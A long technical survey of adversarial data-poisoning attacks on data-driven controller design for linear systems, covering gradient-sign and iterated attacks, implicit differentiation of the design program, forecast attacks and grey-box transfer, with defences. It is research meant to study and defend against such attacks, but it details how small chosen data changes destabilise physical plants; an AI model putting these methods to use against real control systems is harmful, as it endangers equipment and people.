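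Anguluri, Al Makdah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Data-Driven Controllers for Linear Systems*, study partial corruption in more detail. They treat the design method as a differentiable function from data to gain and add Gaussian noise with mean zero to a chosen subset of the state readings. Replacing the closed loop by its first-order approximation, they bound the probability of instability from above by

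2n exp(−(1 − ρ₀)² / (2vκ²))

Here ρ₀ is the spectral radius with clean data, and v combines the noise variances with the squared sensitivities of the corrupted entries. The factor κ represents how strongly changes in the closed-loop matrix affect its eigenvalues. The paper defines κ as the condition number of the closed-loop matrix, but the proof relies on the Bauer–Fike theorem, which uses the condition number of the eigenvector matrix. The paper's definition looks like a mistake, which matters when computing the bound.

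There is also a lower bound on the probability of instability, which approaches one as the noise grows. Both bounds were tested on a simple vehicle model with four states and two inputs, recorded for 500 steps, which gives 2,000 state readings. In each of 10,000 trials per noise level, 50 of these readings were corrupted at random. The estimated probability of instability fell between the two bounds. The lower bound was close to the estimate throughout, but the upper bound was informative only for noise levels between roughly 0.0001 and 0.0015. The controller was a stabilising gain computed by a method of De Persis and Tesi, not an LQR gain.

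In the same example, the largest sensitivity, averaged over 15 trials, fell as the record grew. Anguluri and colleagues conclude that a bounded number of corrupted readings does less harm as data accumulate, provided that the design method does not depend almost entirely on a few readings. They observed this numerically and left the proof for later. The condition matters for unstable systems because their late readings can be far larger than the early ones and may then dominate the design.

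The adversary in the paper only adds random noise. Because v is built from squared sensitivities, the upper bound describes the root-sum-square case and does not cover an adversary who chooses the signs of the perturbations.

### A bound that holds for any perturbation

Sasahara gives a condition that does cover chosen signs. Write ‖·‖ for the largest singular value of a matrix and σ_min(Γ) for the least singular value of Γ, which is close to zero when the recorded inputs and states are nearly dependent. Define the signal-to-perturbation ratio

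μ = min(‖Z‖/‖Δ_Z‖, σ_min(Γ)/‖Δ_Γ‖)

and let N = GPGᵀ, from now on, be computed from the G and P that the designer obtains with the altered data. Proposition 6 of the 2025 paper states that the true closed loop is stable if

1/μ < √(1 + 1/(2‖Z‖²‖N‖)) − 1

The proof uses the designer's own P to test the stability of the true loop. The Lyapunov expressions for the true and apparent loops differ by a matrix whose norm is at most 2‖Z‖²‖N‖(1/μ² + 2/μ). The identity matrix I in the designer's inequality provides a margin. If the difference is smaller than I, the same P proves the true loop stable, and solving for μ gives the condition.

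Weak excitation and large entries in G both make the design more vulnerable to data errors. If the designer of the one-state controller had applied u = 0.1 instead of u = 1, the clean reading would have been 0.01 and σ_min(Γ) would have been 0.1. With negligible input weight, an error of 0.0048, a tenth of the earlier figure, would then be enough to cause instability. The entries of G measure how heavily the design relies on each recorded sample, so a penalty that keeps G small can serve as a defence.

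The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is far from tight. In the one-state example, it guarantees stability when the 0.1 reading is reduced by up to about 0.0018 with negligible input weight, or about 0.0036 with R = 0.01. The true thresholds are 0.048 and 0.089, about 25 times larger. The bound ranks the two designs correctly, which may be enough for comparing experiments or controllers. To get a safety limit from it, a designer would also have to assume a largest plausible perturbation.

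### How much performance small errors cost

Most small errors have little effect. For indirect design by certainty equivalence, Mania, Tu and Recht prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that if the estimates of both system matrices are within a small enough ε of the true values, the cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε². Here ε measures the error in the model, not the change in a data entry.

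The square arises because the cost is flat at its minimum. For any stabilising gain K, the excess over the optimal cost is

trace(Σ(K)(K − K*)ᵀ(R + BᵀMB)(K − K*))

where K* is the optimal gain and Σ(K) is the long-run covariance of the state when random disturbances keep pushing the system. The error in the gain is roughly proportional to ε, so the excess cost is roughly proportional to ε². This holds only while Σ(K) stays moderate. As the closed loop approaches instability, disturbances die out more and more slowly, Σ(K) grows without limit, and the quadratic rule breaks down.

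The one-state example with R = 0.01 shows both regimes:

| Error in b | Extra cost on the true system |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.08 | 102% |
| 0.088 | about 1,200% |
| 0.089 | unstable |

No single limit on ε works for every system. Mania and colleagues show this by comparing a = 1, b = ε with a = 1, b = 0. The two systems differ by only ε, but when b = 0 the input has no effect and no gain can stabilise the system. A system whose input has little effect is therefore vulnerable to very small errors. The theorem's constant is also too large to give a usable limit. It contains the fifteenth power of a number that exceeds the norms of A, B, M and K. In the one-state example, this factor alone is above 10³³ after the weights are rescaled as the theorem requires.

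An earlier robust method by Dean and coauthors guarantees an excess cost proportional to ε, whereas the guarantee for certainty equivalence is proportional to ε². The robust method's bound is therefore worse when the model is accurate, but its stability guarantee holds for much larger errors. If noise is the only concern, certainty equivalence becomes attractive as data accumulate, because the estimation error from N samples falls roughly as 1/√N and the excess cost therefore falls as 1/N. But if an attacker shifts the data consistently, more data do not reduce the resulting error, and the robust method's tolerance of larger errors may justify its worse bound on excess cost.

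The quadratic rule also limits attackers who want to raise the cost without making the loop unstable. In the one-state example, an error of about 0.08 doubles the cost, and an error of 0.089 makes the loop unstable. To at least double the cost but keep the loop stable, an attacker has to keep the error between those two values, which would require knowing the system well.

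## How does this differ from fooling an image classifier?

Adversarial perturbations became well known through image classifiers. An attacker slightly changes every pixel of a picture, and a neural network that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it. Sasahara adapted the standard method for computing such changes to data-driven control. The mathematics carries over fairly well, but the attacker alters something different and causes a different kind of harm.

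### The fast gradient sign method

The classifier attack starts from a network that has finished training, so its weights θ are fixed. The attacker changes one input, a vector p of N pixel values with the correct label y. The loss J(θ, p, y) is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For a small change η in the pixels,

J(θ, p + η, y) ≈ J(θ, p, y) + g₁η₁ + … + g_Nη_N

where g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel i. This is the same kind of first-order sum as the one for the spectral radius, so an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε again gives every change the sign of its derivative:

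η = ε sign(g)

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because one backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the worst perturbation exactly, because the loss depends on the pixels only through one weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a photograph, altering each pixel by 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

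Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of image classifiers to the number of pixels. Many tiny changes, all chosen to push a weighted sum in the same direction, add up to a large change in the sum. A digit image has 784 pixels, so to first order the attacker's advantage over random signs can reach √784 = 28. Sasahara's pendulum record has 43 entries, which lowers the limit to √43 ≈ 6.6. The number of entries therefore explains less of the vulnerability in control.

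The explanation is also disputed for networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks that are linear within each region of their input space. An image and its adversarial version usually lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The method can still work despite this, because it only needs enough of the signs to be right.

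### A wrong label and a wrong gain

Fooling an image classifier leaves its learned weights unchanged, whereas altering the data used to design a controller changes the gain the designer learns. The second attack is therefore closer to poisoning a training set, and Sasahara uses that term, citing a 2012 attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on support vector machines, another type of classifier.

The control counterpart of an altered image would be a false reading fed to a finished controller. In the one-state system with A = 1.2, B = 1 and K = −0.79, suppose that an attacker adds a(t), of size at most ε, to every reading. The state then obeys

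x(t+1) = 0.41x(t) − 0.79a(t)

The effect of each false reading shrinks to 0.41 of its size at every step, so together the false readings can never move the state more than about 1.34ε from where it would have been without them. Bounded false readings cannot make a stable linear loop unstable, but false data used to design the controller can, because they change the factor of 0.41.

The damage also lasts longer, because the controller keeps using the gain computed from the perturbed data. An attacker fooling an image classifier has to alter each picture they want misclassified.

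Both attacks have a threshold. An image that crosses a classifier's decision boundary gets one wrong label, which doesn't affect the next image. In a control loop, each state depends on the previous one, so deviations can grow once the loop becomes unstable. In a simulation of a three-state system in Sasahara's 2023 paper, changes of up to 0.16 per entry raised the spectral radius from below 0.03 to 1.012, above the stability limit of 1. A deviation in the unstable direction then doubles about every 58 steps, whereas with a spectral radius of 0.99 it would halve about every 69.

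The success rates also measure different things. The 89.4% for digits is the share of images that fooled one network. In control, the attack success rate is the share of simulated experiments in which the altered record led to an unstable loop, so each trial involves a new record and a new gain.

### What "imperceptible" means

Researchers judge whether a change to an image is small enough by how it looks to people. Goodfellow and colleagues defend their change of 0.25 per pixel by arguing that people can still read the digits. Sasahara applies a similar standard to control by plotting clean and altered signals that look almost identical, although an engineer can also examine the signals in ways other than looking at a plot.

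Any array of pixel values is a picture, so an attacker can change the pixels independently. The readings in a noise-free record depend on one another, because each state must follow from the previous one under the same A and B. If the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged and the altered record must fit some linear system exactly, the attacker can choose only the apparent A and B and the starting state, which together determine every later reading. For the batch reactor record of De Persis and Tesi, the attacker can choose 16 + 8 + 4 = 28 numbers, but the record contains 64 state readings. The sign method changes all 64 independently, so its output will generally fit no linear system. In a noise-free record, even a 0.1% change to one reading can break equations that should hold to rounding error. Digge and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by requiring the altered data to fit a linear system.

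A very large change, however, can pass unnoticed. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, point out that reversing the sign of every state reading leaves the apparent A unchanged and reverses the apparent B. In the two-step record of the one-state system, the states 1, 1.2 and 0.44 become −1, −1.2 and −0.44. The altered record fits A = 1.2, B = −1 perfectly, so only someone who knows which way the input pushes the state would notice the change. The designer computes a gain of +0.79, and the true closed loop is 1.99.

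Tsuboi and colleagues judge stealth by the size of the system's random disturbances and what the designer already knows about A and B, as well as by the size of the changes. Shinohara and colleagues find that a designer who has only the dataset cannot detect poisoning of unprotected outputs. Outside knowledge therefore plays the role in control that human sight plays for images, and it varies from one plant to the next.

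### Sensitivity without a neural network

The system is linear and the controller is a single matrix rather than a deep network, but the map from data to gain is nonlinear. In a linear classifier, changing every pixel by ε moves the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, whatever the image. By contrast, the gain −a/b from the earlier one-state example changes faster as the estimate of b approaches zero.

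How much a given error in the gain matters is a separate question. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (2025) studies which changes to a gain computed from data preserve its stability guarantee, and lists poisoning as one possible cause of such changes. The data may determine the gain reliably even though the loop tolerates hardly any error in it, or the reverse may be true.

The simple structure does help the defender, because a designer can use convex optimisation to look for one gain that provably keeps the system stable under every perturbation up to a chosen size, although for larger sizes the program may find none. For classifiers, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds freshly altered images to the training set. The error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though they had also made the network larger. These errors were measured on test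 images and don't guarantee robustness to other perturbations.

### Attacking the forecast instead of the data

There is a closer analogue of the image attack in linear-quadratic control. It leaves the controller's design alone and alters a forecast that the controller receives. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, consider a system driven by an outside quantity S(t), such as electricity demand:

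x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + CS(t)

The controller knows A, B and C and plans its inputs for the next T steps from a forecast of S. Stack these inputs into one vector ū and the true values of S into a vector s. The total quadratic cost is then

ūᵀΦū + 2(c + Es)ᵀū + terms without ū

where Φ and E depend only on the system matrices, the weights and T, and c also depends on the starting state. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best plan, ū* = −Φ⁻¹(c + Es). If the attacker adds an error d to the forecast, the plan shifts by −Φ⁻¹Ed. The cost is quadratic and has its minimum at ū*, so this shift raises it by

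dᵀΨd, where Ψ = EᵀΦ⁻¹E

Suppose the attacker can choose any perturbation d with Euclidean length at most δ. Writing d in terms of the eigenvectors of Ψ shows that the worst choice is ±δv₁, where v₁ is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. This increases the control cost by δ²λ₁. Neither the perturbation nor the increase depends on the true series or the starting state, so the attacker needs the model and the weights but no data.

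The fast gradient sign method would fail here because the cost is at its minimum when the forecast is correct, so its gradient with respect to the forecast is zero. An attacker who wants to raise the cost has to use second derivatives, which Ψ contains. Someone who poisons the data of an otherwise optimal design to raise its true cost has the same problem, since that gradient is also zero at the clean data. But the spectral radius generally has a nonzero gradient there, which makes destabilisation a more natural target for a gradient method.

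Li and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated battery with one state, where A = C = Q = R = 1 and B = −1. The operator wants to keep the battery half full while charging and discharging as little as possible. One set of experiments used synthetic series of 50 steps, and the other used 120-hour stretches of real demand from American Electric Power, a utility in the eastern United States.

| Series | δ | Average rise in cost |
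|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.3 | 7.4% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 82% |
| Synthetic | 3 | 740% |
| Real demand | 2 | 85% |
| Real demand | 7 | 1,000% |
| Real demand | 20 | 8,500% |

The increases are nearly proportional to δ², as in the formula. Random perturbations of the same length did significantly less harm. For the 120-hour battery, λ₁ is about 5,900 and the average eigenvalue is about 60, so the worst perturbation does roughly a hundred times as much harm as a random one does on average. All the entries of v₁ have the same sign, so the worst forecast is either too high throughout or too low throughout, and the charge drifts in the same direction every hour.

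Li and colleagues also attacked the controller's limits, using gradients of the planned inputs with respect to the forecast. On real demand, with δ = 20, the largest single input rose by 53% and the sum of the inputs' absolute values by 12%. (The abstract gives 13% for real demand, which is the figure for the synthetic series.) Raising the peak requires altering the forecast only for a short interval, while raising the total requires altering almost every hour.

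None of this affects the stability of the loop. The controller computes wrong inputs only while its forecasts are wrong.

An attacker can also use linear-quadratic control. In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019), the attacker nudges the environment that a fixed forecasting model observes, so that the model's predictions follow a false target. The attack penalises the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the nudges. When the environment is linear, this is a linear-quadratic problem, and the standard solution gives the best attack. Chen and Zhu distinguish batch attacks, in which the attacker acts once, from sequential attacks, in which the attacker acts repeatedly. Tampering with the stored data used to design a controller is a batch attack, like altering an image, whereas falsifying live readings is sequential.

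### What carries over

The gradient method carries over almost unchanged. Sasahara replaces the loss with a closed-loop eigenvalue and the pixels with data entries, then uses the same linear approximation and perturbs each entry according to the sign of its derivative. The derivatives are harder to obtain because the gain is the solution of an optimisation problem rather than the output of a network.

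Perturbations also transfer, to a degree. In image classification, a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to different models learning similar weights from similar data. When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. In control, Sasahara's grey-box attacker relies on changes transferring between records of the same system, and does less well than an attacker who knows the real record. This is probably because the effect of changing a reading depends on the inputs around it, which differ between experiments.

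The gap between worst-case and average-case errors appears in both fields, and it makes random testing a poor guide to security. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise that had the same maximum size, ε, as the attack. The networks still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images after training with noise of ±ε in every pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise uniform between −ε and ε. A control engineer who adds random noise to a record and finds that the resulting gains all stabilise the system likewise learns little about a chosen perturbation of the same size.

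## How is the most damaging small perturbation found when the system is known?

A white-box attacker can search for the altered record that does the most harm. The search takes a lot of computation because the attacker must solve the designer's optimisation problem again for each candidate, and the record may have hundreds of entries to vary. Most published searches follow a gradient, which shows how the harm changes when each entry changes slightly.

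### Attacks on model-reference controllers

Russo and Proutiere first applied this idea to Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning. The designer chooses a model of how the closed loop should respond to a reference signal. Running that model backwards from the recorded outputs y gives the reference signal that would have produced y if the loop had already behaved as desired. Subtracting y from it gives the error that the controller would have seen, and a good controller should turn this error into the recorded inputs u. The controller is a weighted sum of fixed filters, so the designer finds the weights θ by least squares:

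θ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀu

where column i of Φ is the response of filter i to the error.

The attacker looks for altered inputs and outputs whose weights θ′ fit the clean data as badly as possible, which means maximising ‖u − Φθ′‖². Since θ′ depends linearly on the altered inputs, this objective is convex in them. A convex function reaches its maximum on the boundary of the allowed set, so some optimal choice uses the full input budget. The objective is not convex in the altered outputs, which enter through Φ and its inverse. The algorithm therefore alternates between solving for the inputs with a convex–concave method and moving the outputs a step along the gradient, then shrinking the change back to the permitted size. It repeats this until the objective stops rising.

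The gradient comes from the designer's optimality condition. At the designer's solution the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is zero, and it must still be zero after a small change in the data. Differentiating that condition gives the change in θ without a second fit. For the inputs the result is (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ. (The paper prints it with a minus sign, which contradicts its own formula for θ.)

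The test system was a simulated flexible transmission with six controller weights and 512 noise-free samples. In one experiment the input was a short pulse, in the other random noise. The budgets are percentages of the Euclidean norm of the whole signal, and each figure below is the share of 512 simulations that ended with an unstable loop:

| Experiment | Change in inputs | Outputs changed by 1% | By 3.7% | By 5.7% |
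|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 10% | 0.8% | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| Pulse | 20% | 47.1% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Random noise | 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| Random noise | 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

White noise 20% as large as the inputs hardly affected performance. When the attacker did not alter the inputs, the loop became unstable in only one of about 5,000 runs. This reliance on altering inputs makes the attack weaker in practice, since altered inputs are easier to notice than altered outputs.

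In the pulse experiment with a 20% change in inputs, a larger output budget made instability rarer. The attacker was maximising the misfit, and a controller can fit badly without being unstable. In a second variant, the attacker tried to steer the designer towards weights three times the original ones. The weights moved quickly towards the target, but the loop's step response barely changed, so how close two controllers' parameters are is a poor guide to how similarly they behave.

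### Attacks on designs based on the fundamental lemma

Russo and Proutiere also attacked the semidefinite program of De Persis and Tesi, using the same batch reactor. This attacker has no model in advance but computes A and B from the clean record. The objective is

log det((A + BK)(A + BK)ᵀ)

which is the sum of the logarithms of the squared eigenvalue magnitudes. It is a loose stand-in for the spectral radius. If a loop with eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.1 changes to one with 0.5 and 0.5, the objective rises although the loop has moved away from instability.

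A gradient method could not start from zero perturbation, because this version of the design puts no weight on the inputs. With R = 0, the optimal gain satisfies BᵀM(A + BK) = 0, so the unperturbed closed loop has a zero eigenvalue for each input and the objective is minus infinity. The simulations instead used particle swarm optimisation, which compares many candidates and needs no derivatives.

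The attacker can change only the inputs, which simplifies the problem. Without an input weight, the semidefinite program does not contain U, so it returns the same G as it would without the attack, and the gain shifts by exactly Δ_U G. Over 256 simulations for each record length, the loop became unstable at smaller input changes with 50-step records than with 15-step records. In preliminary tests with altered state readings, changes of only 0.001 caused instability.

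### Poisoning the recorded costs

An LQR designer normally chooses Q and R, so an attacker has no data about them to falsify. A reinforcement learner, however, may have to estimate them from recorded rewards, each the negative of the cost at one step. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that estimates A and B by least squares, fits a quadratic cost to the rewards, and computes the optimal policy for the estimated dynamics and cost. The attacker changes only the rewards, and seeks the smallest total change that makes the learner adopt a chosen policy u = K̄x + k̄.

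Fixing the policy in advance makes this problem much easier than a search for instability. Let β be the discount factor, by which the learner weights each later step less than the one before. The conditions for K̄ to be optimal are

βB̂ᵀMÂ + (R + βB̂ᵀMB̂)K̄ = 0

M = βÂᵀM(Â + B̂K̄) + Q

Both equations are linear in the unknowns M, Q and R because the attack leaves Â, B̂ and K̄ fixed. The remaining difficulty is that the learner fits Q and R by solving a semidefinite program. Ma and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the ordinary least-squares fit to the altered rewards already satisfies the program's definiteness constraints. The attack problem is then convex, so a solver finds its global optimum, but the extra requirement may make the attack larger than necessary.

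The attack was tested on a simulated vehicle with four states and two inputs, using 400 noisy steps. The original policy drives the vehicle to the origin, and the attacker wanted it to stop one unit away. The altered rewards produced the target policy to the printed precision. The total change to the rewards had a norm of 0.73, about 0.65% of the original rewards' norm of 112.94.

This attack leaves the gain K practically unchanged and moves only the constant term, from almost zero to (−0.01, 1.35), so the vehicle is as stable as before but parks in the wrong place. The attacker can only choose a target that is optimal for some quadratic cost on the estimated system. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, King, Do and Chen (2023) steer a similar learner by altering the recorded states instead. The constraints then contain products of unknowns, so solving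 the problem efficiently required a special algorithm.

### From an eigenvalue to a sign for every entry

Sasahara uses the directed gradient sign method to search directly for a perturbation that makes the closed loop unstable. The method adapts the fast gradient sign method used on images, and it requires the derivative of a closed-loop eigenvalue with respect to each data entry.

Write F = A + BK, and let λ be an eigenvalue of F with right eigenvector v, so that Fv = λv, and left eigenvector w, so that wᵀF = λwᵀ. A small change in the data changes the gain by dK. Differentiating Fv = λv gives

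B dK v + F dv = dλ v + λ dv

Multiplying by wᵀ from the left turns F dv into λwᵀdv, which cancels the last term. What remains is

dλ = wᵀB dK v / (wᵀv)

The formula requires wᵀv to be nonzero, which holds when λ is not a repeated eigenvalue.

Eigenvalues of a real matrix can be complex, and then so is dλ. A complex number has no sign, so the attacker needs to know something simpler, namely whether the eigenvalue moves towards the unit circle. Its distance from the origin changes by

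d|λ| = (Re λ · Re dλ + Im λ · Im dλ) / |λ|

The numerator is the dot product of λ and dλ, treated as vectors in the plane. Suppose λ = 0.6 + 0.6i, which has magnitude 0.85. An entry with derivative 1 − 0.5i has a dot product of 0.3, so increasing it moves the eigenvalue away from the origin. An entry with derivative −1 + 0.5i has a dot product of −0.3, so the attacker decreases it. If both change by 0.1, the linear approximation puts the eigenvalue at 0.8 + 0.5i, with magnitude 0.94. An entry with derivative 1 − i has a dot product of 0, so to first order, changing it only rotates the eigenvalue around the origin and doesn't help the attacker.

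The attack then adds ε to each entry whose dot product is positive and subtracts ε from each entry whose dot product is negative. The 2023 version tries each eigenvalue in turn and raises ε until the true loop becomes unstable. The 2025 version follows only the largest eigenvalue.

A single step can overshoot or stop short because the gain depends nonlinearly on the data. The iterated version, which Kaminaga and Sasahara introduced in 2024, recomputes the gradient after each step:

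Δ ← trunc(Δ + α∇ρ(A + BK(D + Δ)))

Here α is the step size, and trunc limits any entry whose magnitude exceeds ε to ±ε. The update uses the gradient itself, not its sign, so an entry with little influence changes only slightly.

Increasing the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue step by step can lead to an edge of the stable range that takes a larger perturbation to reach. In the earlier one-state example with a = 1.1, b = 0.1 and R = 0.01, the clean closed-loop eigenvalue was 0.40, and lowering the 0.1 reading by 0.089 destabilised the loop by moving the eigenvalue through zero to −1. Because 0.40 is positive, the gradient method instead raises the reading to push the eigenvalue towards +1, which takes a rise of about 0.99, eleven times as large. Further iterations continue in the same direction. Starting the search from several random perturbations would give it a chance of finding the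 smaller destabilising change.

### Differentiating the designer's program

The last quantity needed is dK, the change in the gain. Direct design has no formula for K in terms of the data, because it computes the gain by solving a semidefinite program. The change can be estimated by moving each data entry slightly up and down, solving the program both times and taking the difference, but this is slow. The suspension model in Sasahara's tests has four states and two inputs, and its 12-step record has 120 entries, so one gradient takes 240 solutions. These took about 100 seconds, so fifty iterations would take over 80 minutes.

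Implicit differentiation needs only one solution. The principle is easiest to see with a designer who minimises the cost of a single step, RK² + (a + bK)². The best gain satisfies

RK + b(a + bK) = 0

If the estimate of b changes, K must change so that the equation still holds, and therefore

(R + b²)dK + (a + 2bK)db = 0

With a = 1.1, b = 0.1 and R = 0.03, the gain is −2.75, and we can compute dK/db = −13.75 from the second equation without solving the design problem again.

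For the semidefinite program, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem, replace the first equation. They involve the program's unknowns, L and S, and a matrix Λ of multipliers that measure how strongly each constraint binds. Differentiating these conditions gives linear equations for the changes in L, S and Λ, and the change in K follows from K = UL(XL)⁻¹.

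As usually written, these conditions do not determine the changes uniquely. One of them, trace(FΛ) = 0, gives only one equation. F now denotes the matrix that the program requires to have no negative eigenvalue. If two matrices have no negative eigenvalues and their product has zero trace, the product itself is zero. Sasahara therefore replaces the condition with FΛ = 0, which gives an equation for every entry of the matrix. The solution was then unique in the simulations, though there is no proof that it always is.

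The method also assumes that the gain varies smoothly with the data, which fails for the plain program when the record is longer than n + m steps. G can then change without changing ΓG. On clean data, such changes also leave ZG unchanged, so L is not unique and has no derivative. If the data are slightly inconsistent and T is at least 2n + m, some choice of G generally gives Z̃G = 0 with K = 0. The objective value of that solution is trace(Q), the lowest the constraints allow, so a tiny inconsistency can make the computed gain jump to zero and leave an unstable plant uncontrolled.

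Sasahara attacks a version with a penalty γ‖ΠG‖², where Π = I − Γ†Γ selects the part of G that does not affect ΓG. The penalty makes the solution unique on clean data. A small γ presumably replaces the jump with a steep slope, which would help the attacker. The reactor design of Russo and Proutiere had no such penalty, which may be why such small changes to the state readings were enough.

Across the six test systems, implicit differentiation was 68 to 75 times faster than finite differences. Also using exact formulas for the intermediate derivatives reduced the time to between 0.38 and 0.48 seconds per gradient, about as long as it takes to solve the program once. Memory then becomes the limit. With ten states, ten inputs and ten time steps, one intermediate matrix has 48 million entries. Doubling all three numbers would make it 64 times larger, and it alone would need about 25 gigabytes.

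### What the attacks achieved in simulation

In Sasahara's 2023 pendulum test, random perturbations had to be about ten times as large as those of the single-step attack to have the same effect. The test used 50 noise-free records of 10 steps, sampled every 0.01 seconds. The input weight R was only 10⁻⁵, close to the fragile case where R is negligible.

The 2025 tests covered six standard models with an input weight of 0.01 and a sampling period of 0.1 seconds. The starting states and inputs were random, and the records were noise-free and 2(n + m) steps long. The iterated attack needed the smallest perturbations in all six. The middle column below gives a relative perturbation size at which this attack succeeded in every trial against the weakest penalty Sasahara lists for that system. The last column shows, for each system, the gap mentioned earlier between the attack and uniform random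 noise. Sasahara measured this gap separately at γ = 1.

| System | Size at which all attacks succeeded | Random noise needed, relative to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Motor position | 0.1% | about 10 times |
| Suspension | 0.01% | about 100 times |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.1% | about 10 times |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.001% | about 100 times |
| Ball and beam | 0.1% | about 10 times |
| Triple tank | 1% | about 10 times |

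Each setting had only 20 trials. If 10 of 20 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. A tenfold or hundredfold difference in perturbation size is unlikely to come from sampling error alone, but the sizes themselves are approximate.

The smallest figures also depend on the record having no measurement error. A 16-bit sensor rounds its readings to steps of about 0.0015% of its range, which is more than the change that defeated the aircraft-pitch design. A designer with ordinary sensors would probably need a stronger penalty to cope with measurement error even without an attacker. Stronger penalties also made the attacks less successful.

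The triple-tank attack, which moved the largest closed-loop eigenvalue from 0.0012 to 1.0016, had a relative limit of 0.5%. The tanks are stable without any controller, with eigenvalues of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90, so even the slowest deviation halves in about 2.3 seconds. The poisoned controller was therefore worse than none, and the operator could restore stability by switching it off, which would not work for a plant such as an inverted pendulum. The eigenvalue ended so close to 1 because the algorithm stops as soon as the spectral radius reaches 1, so it does not show how unstable the attacker could have made the loop under the same limit.

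Tsuboi and colleagues tested the iterated attack again in 2026, on the suspension model with 15 noise-free steps and 80 trials per setting. They ran 20 iterations and replaced the spectral radius in the gradient with ‖(A + BK)²⁰‖^(1/20), using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). This quantity is close to the spectral radius and stays smooth where two eigenvalues have the same magnitude. Without any perturbation, the closed loop had a spectral radius of 0.924. The attack raised it to 1.143 with a relative limit of 1%, whereas random noise of up to 10% raised it only to 0.948.

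Increasing the limit from 1% to 20% raised the spectral radius only from 1.143 to 1.234. A different search by the same team, which applies one linear transformation to all the state readings, reached 2.674 with a similar total change. That search did not have the same cap on each entry, so the comparison is not exact, but the iterated method probably stopped far short of the worst case. For small total changes, the iterated method did more damage.

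The destabilisation tests by Sasahara and by Tsuboi and colleagues all use systems with fewer than five states and records of at most 15 steps. The 2023 demonstration with changes of up to 0.16 per entry did include noise, but its standard deviation was only 0.05. The longer records come from attacks on other learners, where Russo and Proutiere used 512 noise-free samples and Ma and colleagues used 400 noisy ones. The main destabilisation tests also assumed a white-box attacker, although Digge and colleagues show that an attacker doesn't need to know the model.

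## What can an attacker do without a model of the system?

The gradient attacks require the system matrices, the design method and the exact data record. An attacker who lacks one of these can still do damage, but usually has to change the data more, by an amount that depends on what is missing.

### Knowing the system but not the record

Sasahara's grey-box attacker computes a perturbation for a simulated record and adds it to the real record. In the 2023 pendulum test, Sasahara compared the perturbation sizes needed with and without access to the real record, and concluded that perturbations transfer from one record to another. They also transferred when the attacker did not know the penalty strength γ and assumed a value of 0.1.

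The attack was less effective in the 2025 tests on six systems. An attacker without the real record typically needed perturbations 10 to 100 times as large to reach a success rate comparable to that of an attacker who had it. Sasahara called the transfer moderate.

These verdicts are compatible. The 2023 test showed that a perturbation computed for one record can harm a design based on another, and the 2025 tests measured the loss. The 2025 tests also seem to have used the iterated attack, whereas the 2023 test used a single step. Iteration makes the white-box attack stronger, so the ratio of its effect to that of the grey-box attack grows even if the grey-box attack does no worse.

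Iteration may also overfit the perturbation to the simulated record. In image classification, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) attributes the poor transfer of iterated attacks between networks to such overfitting, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that single-step attacks transferred better than iterated ones. This is a guess for control, because Sasahara did not compare the two methods for an attacker without the real record.

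A more basic obstacle is that the attacker does not know the signs of the inputs. In the one-state example with a = 1.1, b = 0.1 and negligible input weight, suppose the attacker expects an input of 1 and a reading of 0.1, and plans to subtract 0.05 so that the input looks half as strong as it is. If the engineer instead applies −1, the reading is −0.1, and the same subtraction turns it into −0.15. The input then looks one and a half times as strong as it is, and the engineer's loop stays stable.

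The same happens with longer records. Reversing every sign in a genuine record D gives another genuine record, −D, which leads to the same gain. Adding Δ to −D therefore has the same effect as adding −Δ to D. In the 2025 tests, the starting states and inputs came from normal distributions centred on zero, so D and −D were equally likely. To first order, a perturbation computed without the genuine record therefore lowers the spectral radius as often as it raises it. High success rates require perturbations large enough for the first-order approximation to fail, as with random noise.

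The grey-box attacker still beat random noise in most of the six systems, but not by much. The white-box attacker's advantage over noise was only about tenfold to a hundredfold, so losing a factor of 10 to 100 removes most of it.

Sasahara suggests keeping the data confidential as a practical defence. The inputs need as much protection as the readings, because an attacker who knows A and B can compute an entire noise-free record from the inputs and the starting state. An engineer who reuses a standard test signal may therefore reveal most of the record.

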